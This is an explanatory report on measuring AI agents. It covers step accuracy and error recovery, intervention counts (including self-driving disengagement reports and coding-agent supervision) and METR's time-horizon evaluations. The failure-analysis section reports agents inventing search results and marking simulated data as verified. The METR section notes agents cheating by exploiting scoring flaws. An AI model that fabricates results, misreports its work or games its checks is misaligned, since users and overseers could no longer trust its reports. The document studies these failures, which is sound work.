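| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% | 58% |

Raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 0.25 lifts survival from about 0.1 to about 0.6. A contaminated run can leave that state only by recovering or failing, so it fails before recovering with probability b ÷ (b + r). With r = 0.25, that is 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one in six. The agent still makes an error on 3% of its clean steps, but only about 0.5% of clean steps produce an error that leads to failure. To survive as often without recovering, an agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% to less than 0.6%.

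A run that is still contaminated at step 100 has survived, but its result may well be wrong, so the last column is closer to a completion rate than the survival rate is. Wang and colleagues chose the probabilities for illustration and did not measure them in real agents.

Real agents' chance of recovery probably depends heavily on how visible the error is. In Obada Kraishan's tests with faulty tools, which Wang and colleagues cite, agents noticed 91% of faults that produced an explicit error message but only 59% of those that returned a plausible wrong value. This may help explain why the results on long tasks disagree. In the running-total experiment, the model got no sign that its total was wrong, whereas in the API workflows, a rejected request came back with a message describing the problem.

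Builders can also add checks themselves. Wang and colleagues cite work by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues in which a system completed a million-step task by splitting it into small pieces, checking each piece for errors and voting among several answers. Under the simple formula, an agent without such checks could average no more than about one error in 1.4 million steps to have an even chance of finishing.

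### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents to find out where errors enter and why the agents don't correct them. Most of the tasks were research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure and whether anything in the transcript contradicted it.

Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs by following a written protocol. Wang and colleagues have not yet had people annotate a sample in the same way, but they did compare Claude's answers with existing human labels for 88 of the runs. Those labels mark the step where a correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's answer matched the human label exactly in 45% of these runs and was within one step of it in 59%. When they differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, which is partly to be expected because it was looking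 for the origin of the error.

Faults occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, but their visible results appeared much later, after a median gap of 67% of the run's length. In 42% of runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on anyway. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

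An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the same false belief, so it ended up in the same loop again. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

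The study included only failed runs and recorded only faults whose effects lasted until the failure, so it left out any error that an agent had fully repaired. Agents did recover from some errors in these runs. The human labels sometimes marked an earlier error that the agent corrected before a different one caused the failure. The study helps explain how recovery breaks down, but it can't supply the recovery rate that the three-state model needs.

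### What this means for the choice of measure

Step accuracy leaves out recovery, so agents that differ only in how often they recover get the same score. An evaluator could also report the recovery rate, but would then have to decide when each error began and when the agent had corrected it. The human labelers and Claude disagreed about the exact step in more than half of the runs, partly because they were answering different questions.

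Step accuracy can also change with the agent's history. In the running-total experiment, the same model was more accurate after a correct transcript than after a flawed one. Step accuracy measured in short, clean tests may therefore be too high an estimate for the later part of a long run.

The completion rate accounts for recovery from mistakes without anyone having to define recovery. A run counts as a success if the agent makes ten mistakes but repairs them all and delivers a correct result, and as a failure if it makes one mistake and never notices. An agent's record on 100-step jobs therefore predicts how often it will finish such jobs better than its accuracy on single steps does.

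A completion rate doesn't show where a run went wrong. In the API workflows, an agent that did all the work but left a field out of its answer scored zero, the same as one that never logged in. Some failures aren't the agent's fault. Wang and colleagues searched the original transcripts of 58 runs by one system and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request and stopped the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

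The problem gets worse as runs get longer, because a long run has more places to fail but still produces only one pass-or-fail result. Chen and colleagues found that researchers are responding by scoring the steps as well, both to train agents and to diagnose their failures. A developer can use those scores to find what to repair, then use new runs of the whole task to check whether the repair made the agent finish more often.

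## What do counts of human interventions measure?

A count of interventions measures how often people stepped in, which depends on the agent's mistakes but also on who was watching and which actions the software required them to approve. The count helps with planning how much supervision an agent will need in a given workplace, but it is much less useful for working out what the agent could do alone.

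### The case for counting

People who use agents at work care about interventions because each one takes up their attention. If an agent stops every ten minutes with a question, its user can't do much else, even if every job succeeds. Frequent requests can also make supervision worse. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people get so used to approving actions that they stop considering them carefully.

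Interventions are also easy to record outside the laboratory, because the software can log a correction or a press of the stop button as it happens. For its 2026 study, Anthropic could draw on 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, its coding agent. A completion rate would be harder to calculate. Most real work, unlike a benchmark, doesn't come with a way of checking the result, so somebody would have to review every finished job.

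Third, the count can show progress while the agent still completes almost no runs without help. Suppose an agent needs corrections at random and independently, with an average of m per run. The share of runs that need none is then e^(−m), as in the survival curve for a constant hazard rate.

| Average corrections needed per run | Runs that need none |
|---|---|
| 20 | almost none |
| 10 | 0.005% |
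| 5 | 0.7% |
| 2.5 | 8% |
| 1.25 | 29% |
| 0.625 | 54% |

An agent that improves from 20 corrections per run to 5 has become much easier to work with. But in 100 runs of each version, an evaluator would probably see no unaided completions from the older version and at most one from the newer.

### Disengagements in California

California collected counts of this kind from self-driving cars for about a decade. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the self-driving mode, either because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each company testing on public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a yearly report listing its disengagements, the cause of each one, who had initiated it, and the miles its cars had driven. Waymo (2019) reported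 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles for 2018, or one every 11,017 miles.

At the time, Waymo said the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car does its job. A year later, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt of Cruise, a competitor, called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most purposes other than the DMV's. Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%, so Vogt was criticising a number that made Cruise look better, although companies have an obvious reason to dislike public rankings. The DMV's spokesman also said the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

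Rates were hard to compare partly because companies tested under different conditions. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, they chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and the reports left out some of their work, such as simulations and driving on private roads or in other states. A company that tested on busy city streets could have a worse rate than one that kept to quiet suburbs, even with better software.

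Disengagement rates also depend on the test drivers. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier study in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the rate may fall because drivers come to trust a vehicle, with no change in the system. The rate may also change if companies adjust how readily the software hands back control.

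Even the definition was open to interpretation. The regulation covered takeovers required for safety, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for dropping the requirement in 2026 described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could have reported different numbers by reading the rule differently.

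The DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and its new regulations of 28 April 2026 replaced them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead. Companies must still report takeovers by test drivers, but only those in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They must also report miles travelled, cases where a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it, and hard braking during tests.

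The hard-braking measure counts any braking in self-driving mode, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. Because this definition is numerical, the same braking would give the same count whether the test driver was nervous or relaxed. The takeover count still depends on someone's judgment of whether a malfunction was the reason for the takeover.

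### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code asks its users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted it more. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

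Experienced users interrupt the agent almost twice as often as new users, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it works worse for them. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check actions beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks. If approvals were counted as interventions too, experienced users would probably intervene less often than new users, since they approve far fewer actions by hand.

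About a fifth of interruptions had nothing to do with an error. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude classified the interruptions, and Anthropic could not check the conversations by hand for privacy reasons.

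Logs don't always show whether a message is an intervention. In a separate 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. In a four-turn session, the three prompts after the first may correct the agent's work or ask for something new, so an evaluator could count anywhere from zero to three interventions.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count an agent's questions as interventions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If questions count against an agent, its developers can improve the score by training it to guess, but if they don't count, an agent can ask about everything and still look independent.

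Across the wider range of agents that use Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex. Taken as a measure of ability, this would mean that agents need more help to edit a line of code than to write a compiler. A likelier reason is that nobody wants to approve hundreds of actions one at a time. (Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.)

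A product's settings can change the count even when the model stays the same. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats in its auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once, compared with roughly 40% that some of its business customers had seen previously. In auto-review mode, a classifier checks actions that need judgement. When it blocks one, it sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something safer before the user is interrupted.

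In a cleaner comparison, Kolluri and colleagues first required human approval for every action with real consequences, then only for actions that broke a security policy. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, this change cut the total number of approvals on completed tasks by about a third, from 48.2 to 32.4 (averaged over five repetitions), and the agent completed just as many tasks.

Counts are easier to interpret when one group keeps using the same product. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent probably explains part of this, but the staff had also gained experience and the product had improved. Across all users, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no sudden jumps when new models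 came out. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models could already work more independently than people let them.

### The runs nobody saw finish

Once a person intervenes in a run, nobody can see how it would have ended otherwise. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 runs and intervenes in 40, and 54 of the other 60 end correctly. These counts don't show how often the agent would have succeeded without a supervisor.

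If all 40 of the interrupted runs would have failed, the answer is 54%. If all 40 would have succeeded, it is 94%. The data are consistent with anything in between:

lowest possible rate = runs correct with no intervention ÷ all runs

highest possible rate = (runs correct with no intervention + runs with an intervention) ÷ all runs

The two figures differ by the share of runs with an intervention, here 40 percentage points. The lower figure is also the intervention-free completion rate. Measured under supervision, that rate is therefore a minimum for what the agent would achieve alone, assuming the supervisor's presence didn't affect the uninterrupted runs.

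Dividing 54 by 60 gives a success rate of 90%, which would be right only if the interrupted runs had been going as well as the others. Supervisors usually step in because a run looks bad, but they can misjudge it. In this example, the supervisor let six failures through and may have interrupted many runs that were fine.

These ranges can make it impossible to rank two agents. Suppose a more relaxed supervisor watches 100 runs by a second agent and intervenes in 10, and 70 of the other 90 end correctly. The second agent's success rate without supervision is between 70% and 80%. It had fewer interventions and completed more runs without one, but the first agent might still succeed more often without supervision if its supervisor was too cautious.

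Developers of self-driving cars can narrow the range with simulation. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* distinguishes takeovers that prevented a collision or other safety incident from precautionary ones, where a simulation shows that the car would have coped. Evaluators of software agents could similarly save the agent's state at the moment of intervention and let a copy continue in an isolated environment. If they did this for 20 of the 40 interrupted runs, chosen at random, and 5 of the copies succeeded, they would estimate that 10 of the 40 would have succeeded without intervention, bringing the total to 64 of all 100 runs. Running some tasks without a supervisor is simpler where a failure would do no harm.

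### Measuring partial independence

Intervention-free completion gives an agent that needs one small correction the same score as an agent that needs fifty. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting completion with at most k interventions for every value of k. Take 100 runs in which 50 end correctly with no intervention, 20 with one, 10 with two and 5 with four, while 15 fail:

| Interventions allowed (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
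|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 85% |

The whole curve gives readers the total number of interventions in the completed runs as well as the completion rates. At k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the curve is 35, 15, 5, 5 and 0 runs below its final height of 85, and these shortfalls add up to 60. The completed runs had 20 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 60 interventions. The two totals always match because each completed run adds one to the sum of shortfalls for every intervention it had. For example, a run with two interventions is missing from the curve at k = 0 and k = 1, so it adds two.

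Kolluri and colleagues used such curves to compare other agents with their own, Prudentia, which knows the security policies and plans around them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, against 24.3% for the basic agent that needed approval for every action with consequences. With o4-mini and no limit on approvals, an earlier agent, FIDES, completed slightly more tasks than Prudentia (75.7% against 73.2%). But it needed almost twice as many approvals (36.8 against 19.2). A user who has time to approve actions might therefore choose FIDES, while one who wants to leave the agent alone would choose Prudentia.

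Their total leaves out failed tasks. This exclusion is reasonable because in most failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy, and a real supervisor would soon have stopped it. But an agent that fails every task then has a total of zero, so the total is meaningful only alongside a completion rate. The comparison also works because a written policy specifies when an intervention is necessary. If each agent had a different human supervisor, the curves would have all the problems of the disengagement reports.

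*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes kinds of help instead of counting interventions, and defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2, the two share the work. At level 3, the agent consults the user about plans and preferences. At level 4, the user approves actions or removes obstacles, and at level 5, the user only observes.

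In their "assisted evaluation", the evaluator chooses a required success rate, T, and runs the tasks with no help. An agent that reaches T is at level 5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks with level 4 help, then level 3, and so on until the agent reaches T. Suppose an agent completes 55% of tasks alone, 62% with approvals (level 4) and 83% when it can consult someone (level 3). It is at level 3 if T is 80% and at level 4 if T is 60%.

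The first round has no helper, so the evaluator sees how the tasks end without one. This solves the problem of the missing outcomes, but it takes up to five rounds of testing. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the agent probably belongs and moving up or down from there. They present the procedure as a sketch and report no results from it. Human helpers might also get better at the tasks from one round to the next, so a real test would need new helpers or different tasks of equal difficulty.

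The method shows the least help that was enough for an agent to finish the task, but how independently the agent works in everyday use also depends on its design. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. In safety testing, an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money fails a test that allows no help, even though its risks are similar to those of an agent that can earn money on its own.

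In an earlier study from 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure help in order to estimate how likely a model was to complete dangerous tasks that it almost never completed alone. At each step, the model generated several possible next actions, which the researchers sorted from most to least probable. An expert then picked the first one that seemed likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert went, the more information the choice supplied, measured in bits. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) If the expert supplied b bits over the whole task, the estimated chance of success without help was 2^(−b).

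Even picking the top option adds one bit to the total. An agent that needs ten actions, and whose first option is right every time, gets ten bits and an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, or 0.1%, though it might succeed on every attempt. Adding ten trivial steps to the end of the task would cut the estimate to about one in a million but barely change the agent's real chances.

### What an interruption costs

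All of these counts treat interventions as equal, or nearly so. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' examples, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring an action that needs approval. The user can declare the whole email trustworthy, which counts as one intervention, or approve each action separately, which counts as ten. Trusting the whole email is quicker, but it gives the user no chance to stop individual actions.

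Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's time-horizon study, argues that halving the number of interventions an agent needs doesn't necessarily double the amount of work people can automate. The remaining failures will probably be more complex, so each will take more labour to fix. If an agent used to need ten corrections of 6 minutes each and now needs five of 12 minutes each, its user still spends an hour on corrections. To find out how much time an agent saves, Kwa would measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves. That requires detailed usage logs or screen recordings.

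An interruption also takes more of the user's time than the help alone. The user has to leave other work, read enough of the transcript to understand the problem, answer, and resume what they were doing. Suppose everything except answering takes 10 minutes and each answer takes 2. Five questions asked at different times take an hour, while the same five asked together take 20 minutes. In the invoice migration, agent A's 100 corrections fall in 20 runs and agent B's 60 are spread over 60 runs. If the supervisor could deal with each run's corrections in one sitting, A would interrupt them a third as often as B.

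The time an agent spends waiting for an answer also matters. If a user starts a job at midnight and the agent stops to ask a question at ten past, it will have done only ten minutes of work by morning. The log will show one intervention, which may have taken the user a few seconds. Going from one intervention to none can therefore be worth far more than going from five to four, because only a job that needs no intervention can finish while the user sleeps.

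Counts also leave out the time people spend watching. A supervisor who follows an hour-long run and never steps in has spent an hour on it, yet the log shows zero interventions. An employer who wants to know how much time an agent saves would do better to record the total human minutes per correct result, including those spent only watching.

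## How do time-horizon evaluations work, and what have they found?

An intervention-free completion rate depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. An agent that finishes half of a set of week-long jobs is far more capable than one that finishes half of a set of five-minute jobs. Time-horizon evaluations fix the completion rate, usually at 50%, and report how difficult tasks can get before the agent falls below that rate. They measure difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to do the task.

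AI models were improving fast, but they could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) pointed out. METR developed the time-horizon method in response to this mismatch. Its explanation was that agents have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than finding the skill or knowledge for any single step. If so, tasks that take people longer should also be harder for agents, and METR found that the time people needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

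### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, gives looking up a fact online as an example of a four-minute task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes an eight-hour task that involves writing custom programs for graphics chips.

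A task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR then estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it relies on expert estimates.

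Before testing a model on the main set of tasks, METR tries it on a small separate set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then launches six independent runs of each task in the main set, roughly 1,000 in all. The agent works without help until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

The evaluation harness can change the result. When METR switched to new evaluation software, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks, while its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only the GPT-4o change reflected a statistically significant difference in scores.

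METR also checks for runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. AI models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review each one and correct its score if necessary. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

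log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at a 50% chance of success, about 1.39 at 80% and about −1.39 at 20%. Since log2 counts doublings, each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b. A higher a means a more capable agent, and a higher b means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. (METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family doesn't dominate the fit.)

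Setting the log-odds to 0 gives the 50% horizon, and setting them to 1.39 gives the 80% horizon:

50% horizon = 2^(a ÷ b)

80% horizon = 2^((a − 1.39) ÷ b)

### Working through the curve

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and b = 0.7, its log-odds of success fall by 0.7 each time task length doubles. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the tasks must be 1.39 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.98, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 240 ÷ 2^1.98, or about 61 minutes. An 8-hour task is one doubling longer than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are −0.7, or a 33% chance of success.

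With a constant hazard rate, an agent with the same 50% horizon would complete only 25% of 8-hour tasks. The two curves are fairly close for shorter tasks and move far apart for longer ones:

| Human time | METR's curve (b = 0.7) | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

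The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope, b. For a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon would be 92 minutes if b were 1 and 35 minutes if b were 0.5. Two agents with the same 50% horizon may therefore perform quite differently on the shorter jobs that people would trust them with.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, an effect Thomas Kwa described in a January 2026 METR note. Suppose the agent in the example improves only on long tasks, so that its fitted 50% horizon rises to 300 minutes and b falls to 0.5. Its 80% horizon drops from 61 minutes to 44, even though it has not become worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks to fit one.

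An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always complete some of them and always fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

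In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, that figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of success for every task. If an agent has just failed a job near its horizon, running it again therefore has less than an even chance of success.

### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025, METR estimated that AI agents' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 others, often because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. The number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

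The new tasks changed METR's estimates for models it had already tested. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Most of the new horizons were within the old margins of error, but METR acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

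| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, half the central forecast. Cotra did not take this figure literally, because the test set had few tasks hard enough for such a model. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable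 with its existing tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier sets, along with more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times are estimates. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

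At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The newest figure also fits the earlier ones. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, or about ten and a half months at the new rate, and Opus 4.5 came out a year before the update. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is between those METR had calculated in January for growth since 2023 (131 days) and since 2024 (89 days). So the trend has continued, with no clear sign that it is speeding up or slowing down.

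The lengths of the latest horizons are less certain than those of the older ones because they rely on estimated human times. If METR overestimated the human time of every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. Overestimating only the long tasks would make recent growth look too fast, a concern that Kwa credits to a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. For example, if the week-long tasks really take 20 hours, the rise from 5 hours 20 minutes would be 1.9 doublings instead of 2.9, and the doubling time over the same ten and a half months would be 5.5 months instead of 3.6.

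Random errors in the human times also affect the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for this noise could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the horizons moved by as much as a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The only bias the reanalysis could not test was whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also affect the doubling time.

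### Where the models did worse

The November update also included work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

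Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR had only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, said these tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

A likely reason for the gap is how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for good results, which works best when a program can check the answer. That suits coding and mathematics much better than choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Kwa argues that any task a program can score could also serve as training material, so a benchmark made of such tasks, like METR's, will tend to overestimate how well models do elsewhere.

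This limits what an employer can learn from the working-week figure. METR can calculate a horizon only if it can decide whether each run succeeded, and automatic scoring makes it practical to do that a thousand times. The method therefore favours tasks that can be scored automatically, which is the kind of work at which agents have improved fastest.

METR has also begun to rely on fewer, harder tests. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days. They included a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a test of conceptual reasoning based on a collection of rated arguments. METR mainly wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which can't be determined from a time horizon alone.

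### What a time horizon does not mean

According to METR, the hours in an agent's time horizon measure a task's difficulty for people. They don't measure how long the agent can work alone, although people often read them that way. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person, partly because they look fewer things up and can often write a program in one go. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in much less than a day. An agent that runs for a week doesn't necessarily have a long horizon, because it may be stuck.

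The time horizon is also not the length of work that someone can safely hand over. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failure has serious consequences or the result is hard to check. On METR's curve, the 98% horizon for the agent with the four-hour horizon and b = 0.7 is about five minutes. That figure is doubtful, since METR does not consider its data good enough to measure horizons at such high success rates.

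A 50% success rate can still be useful when checking is quick. Suppose a person needs four hours to do a job and 20 minutes to check the agent's version. If the agent succeeds half the time and a failed attempt is worthless, delegating the job saves an average of 100 minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking. If checking takes two hours, delegating saves no time on average. The same time horizon can therefore justify delegating one four-hour job but not another, depending on how long the result takes to check.

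The people METR times don't know the project, so it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who works on the same code every day could be much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Very long horizons are ambiguous about how much human feedback the agent gets, which matters directly for counting interventions. Most projects that take a person months involve working with others, but METR's original tasks were all self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the agent could replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project without feedback. Kwa says there is no right answer, because the set had no tasks in which a person and the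 agent exchange messages over several turns.

A strict rule against interventions hardly matters on a two-hour task, because a person would seldom need feedback in that time either. On a three-year task, the agent would have to work without any feedback for years, which employers don't expect of their staff.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Critics have also questioned the scale of METR's chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that judging whether a new model was a big leap or a small step requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same change in temperature. Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. The chart gives equal space to each doubling of human time, which can lead readers to treat a rise from 3 minutes to 30 as the same amount of progress as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

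Nguyen and Fithian tested this using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They relied on item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that test designers use to estimate how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are from the same answers. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds of success = ability of the AI model − β × difficulty of the task

difficulty of the task = f(log2(human time)) + variation between tasks

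The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's curve, f is a straight line on a logarithmic time scale, so every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian allow f to curve, as long as longer tasks never become easier on average.

The fitted function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. The paper concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

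A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.1 between 2 and 30 minutes and by 0.7 elsewhere. An AI model with a 2-minute horizon would then succeed at about 40% of 30-minute tasks, instead of the 6% that a straight line implies. Raising its log-odds by 0.4 on every task would lengthen its horizon from 2 minutes to 30, a factor of 15. The same improvement would lengthen a 5-hour horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

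Nguyen and Fithian's curves were more accurate than a version of METR's on all 12 measures when tested on tasks not used to fit them. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the different methods gave almost the same curve, so the finding changes estimates of earlier models' horizons more than recent ones.

It also doesn't overturn METR's ranking of the models. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it back into human time, their chart was almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR may have measured ability quite accurately but converted it into the wrong number of minutes for some models.

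METR had answered the general objection before this paper appeared. Kwa concedes that individual horizons are imprecise but defends the method as a way to turn benchmark scores into something people can understand. Kwa cares most about the slope of the trend, which is robust because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. Kwa had also suggested a more flexible curve, but METR wanted a method that was easy to explain, and it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters. When Alexander Barry tried flexible curves for METR, they predicted no better than the simple one, probably because Barry fitted a separate curve to each AI model instead of one shared by all models.

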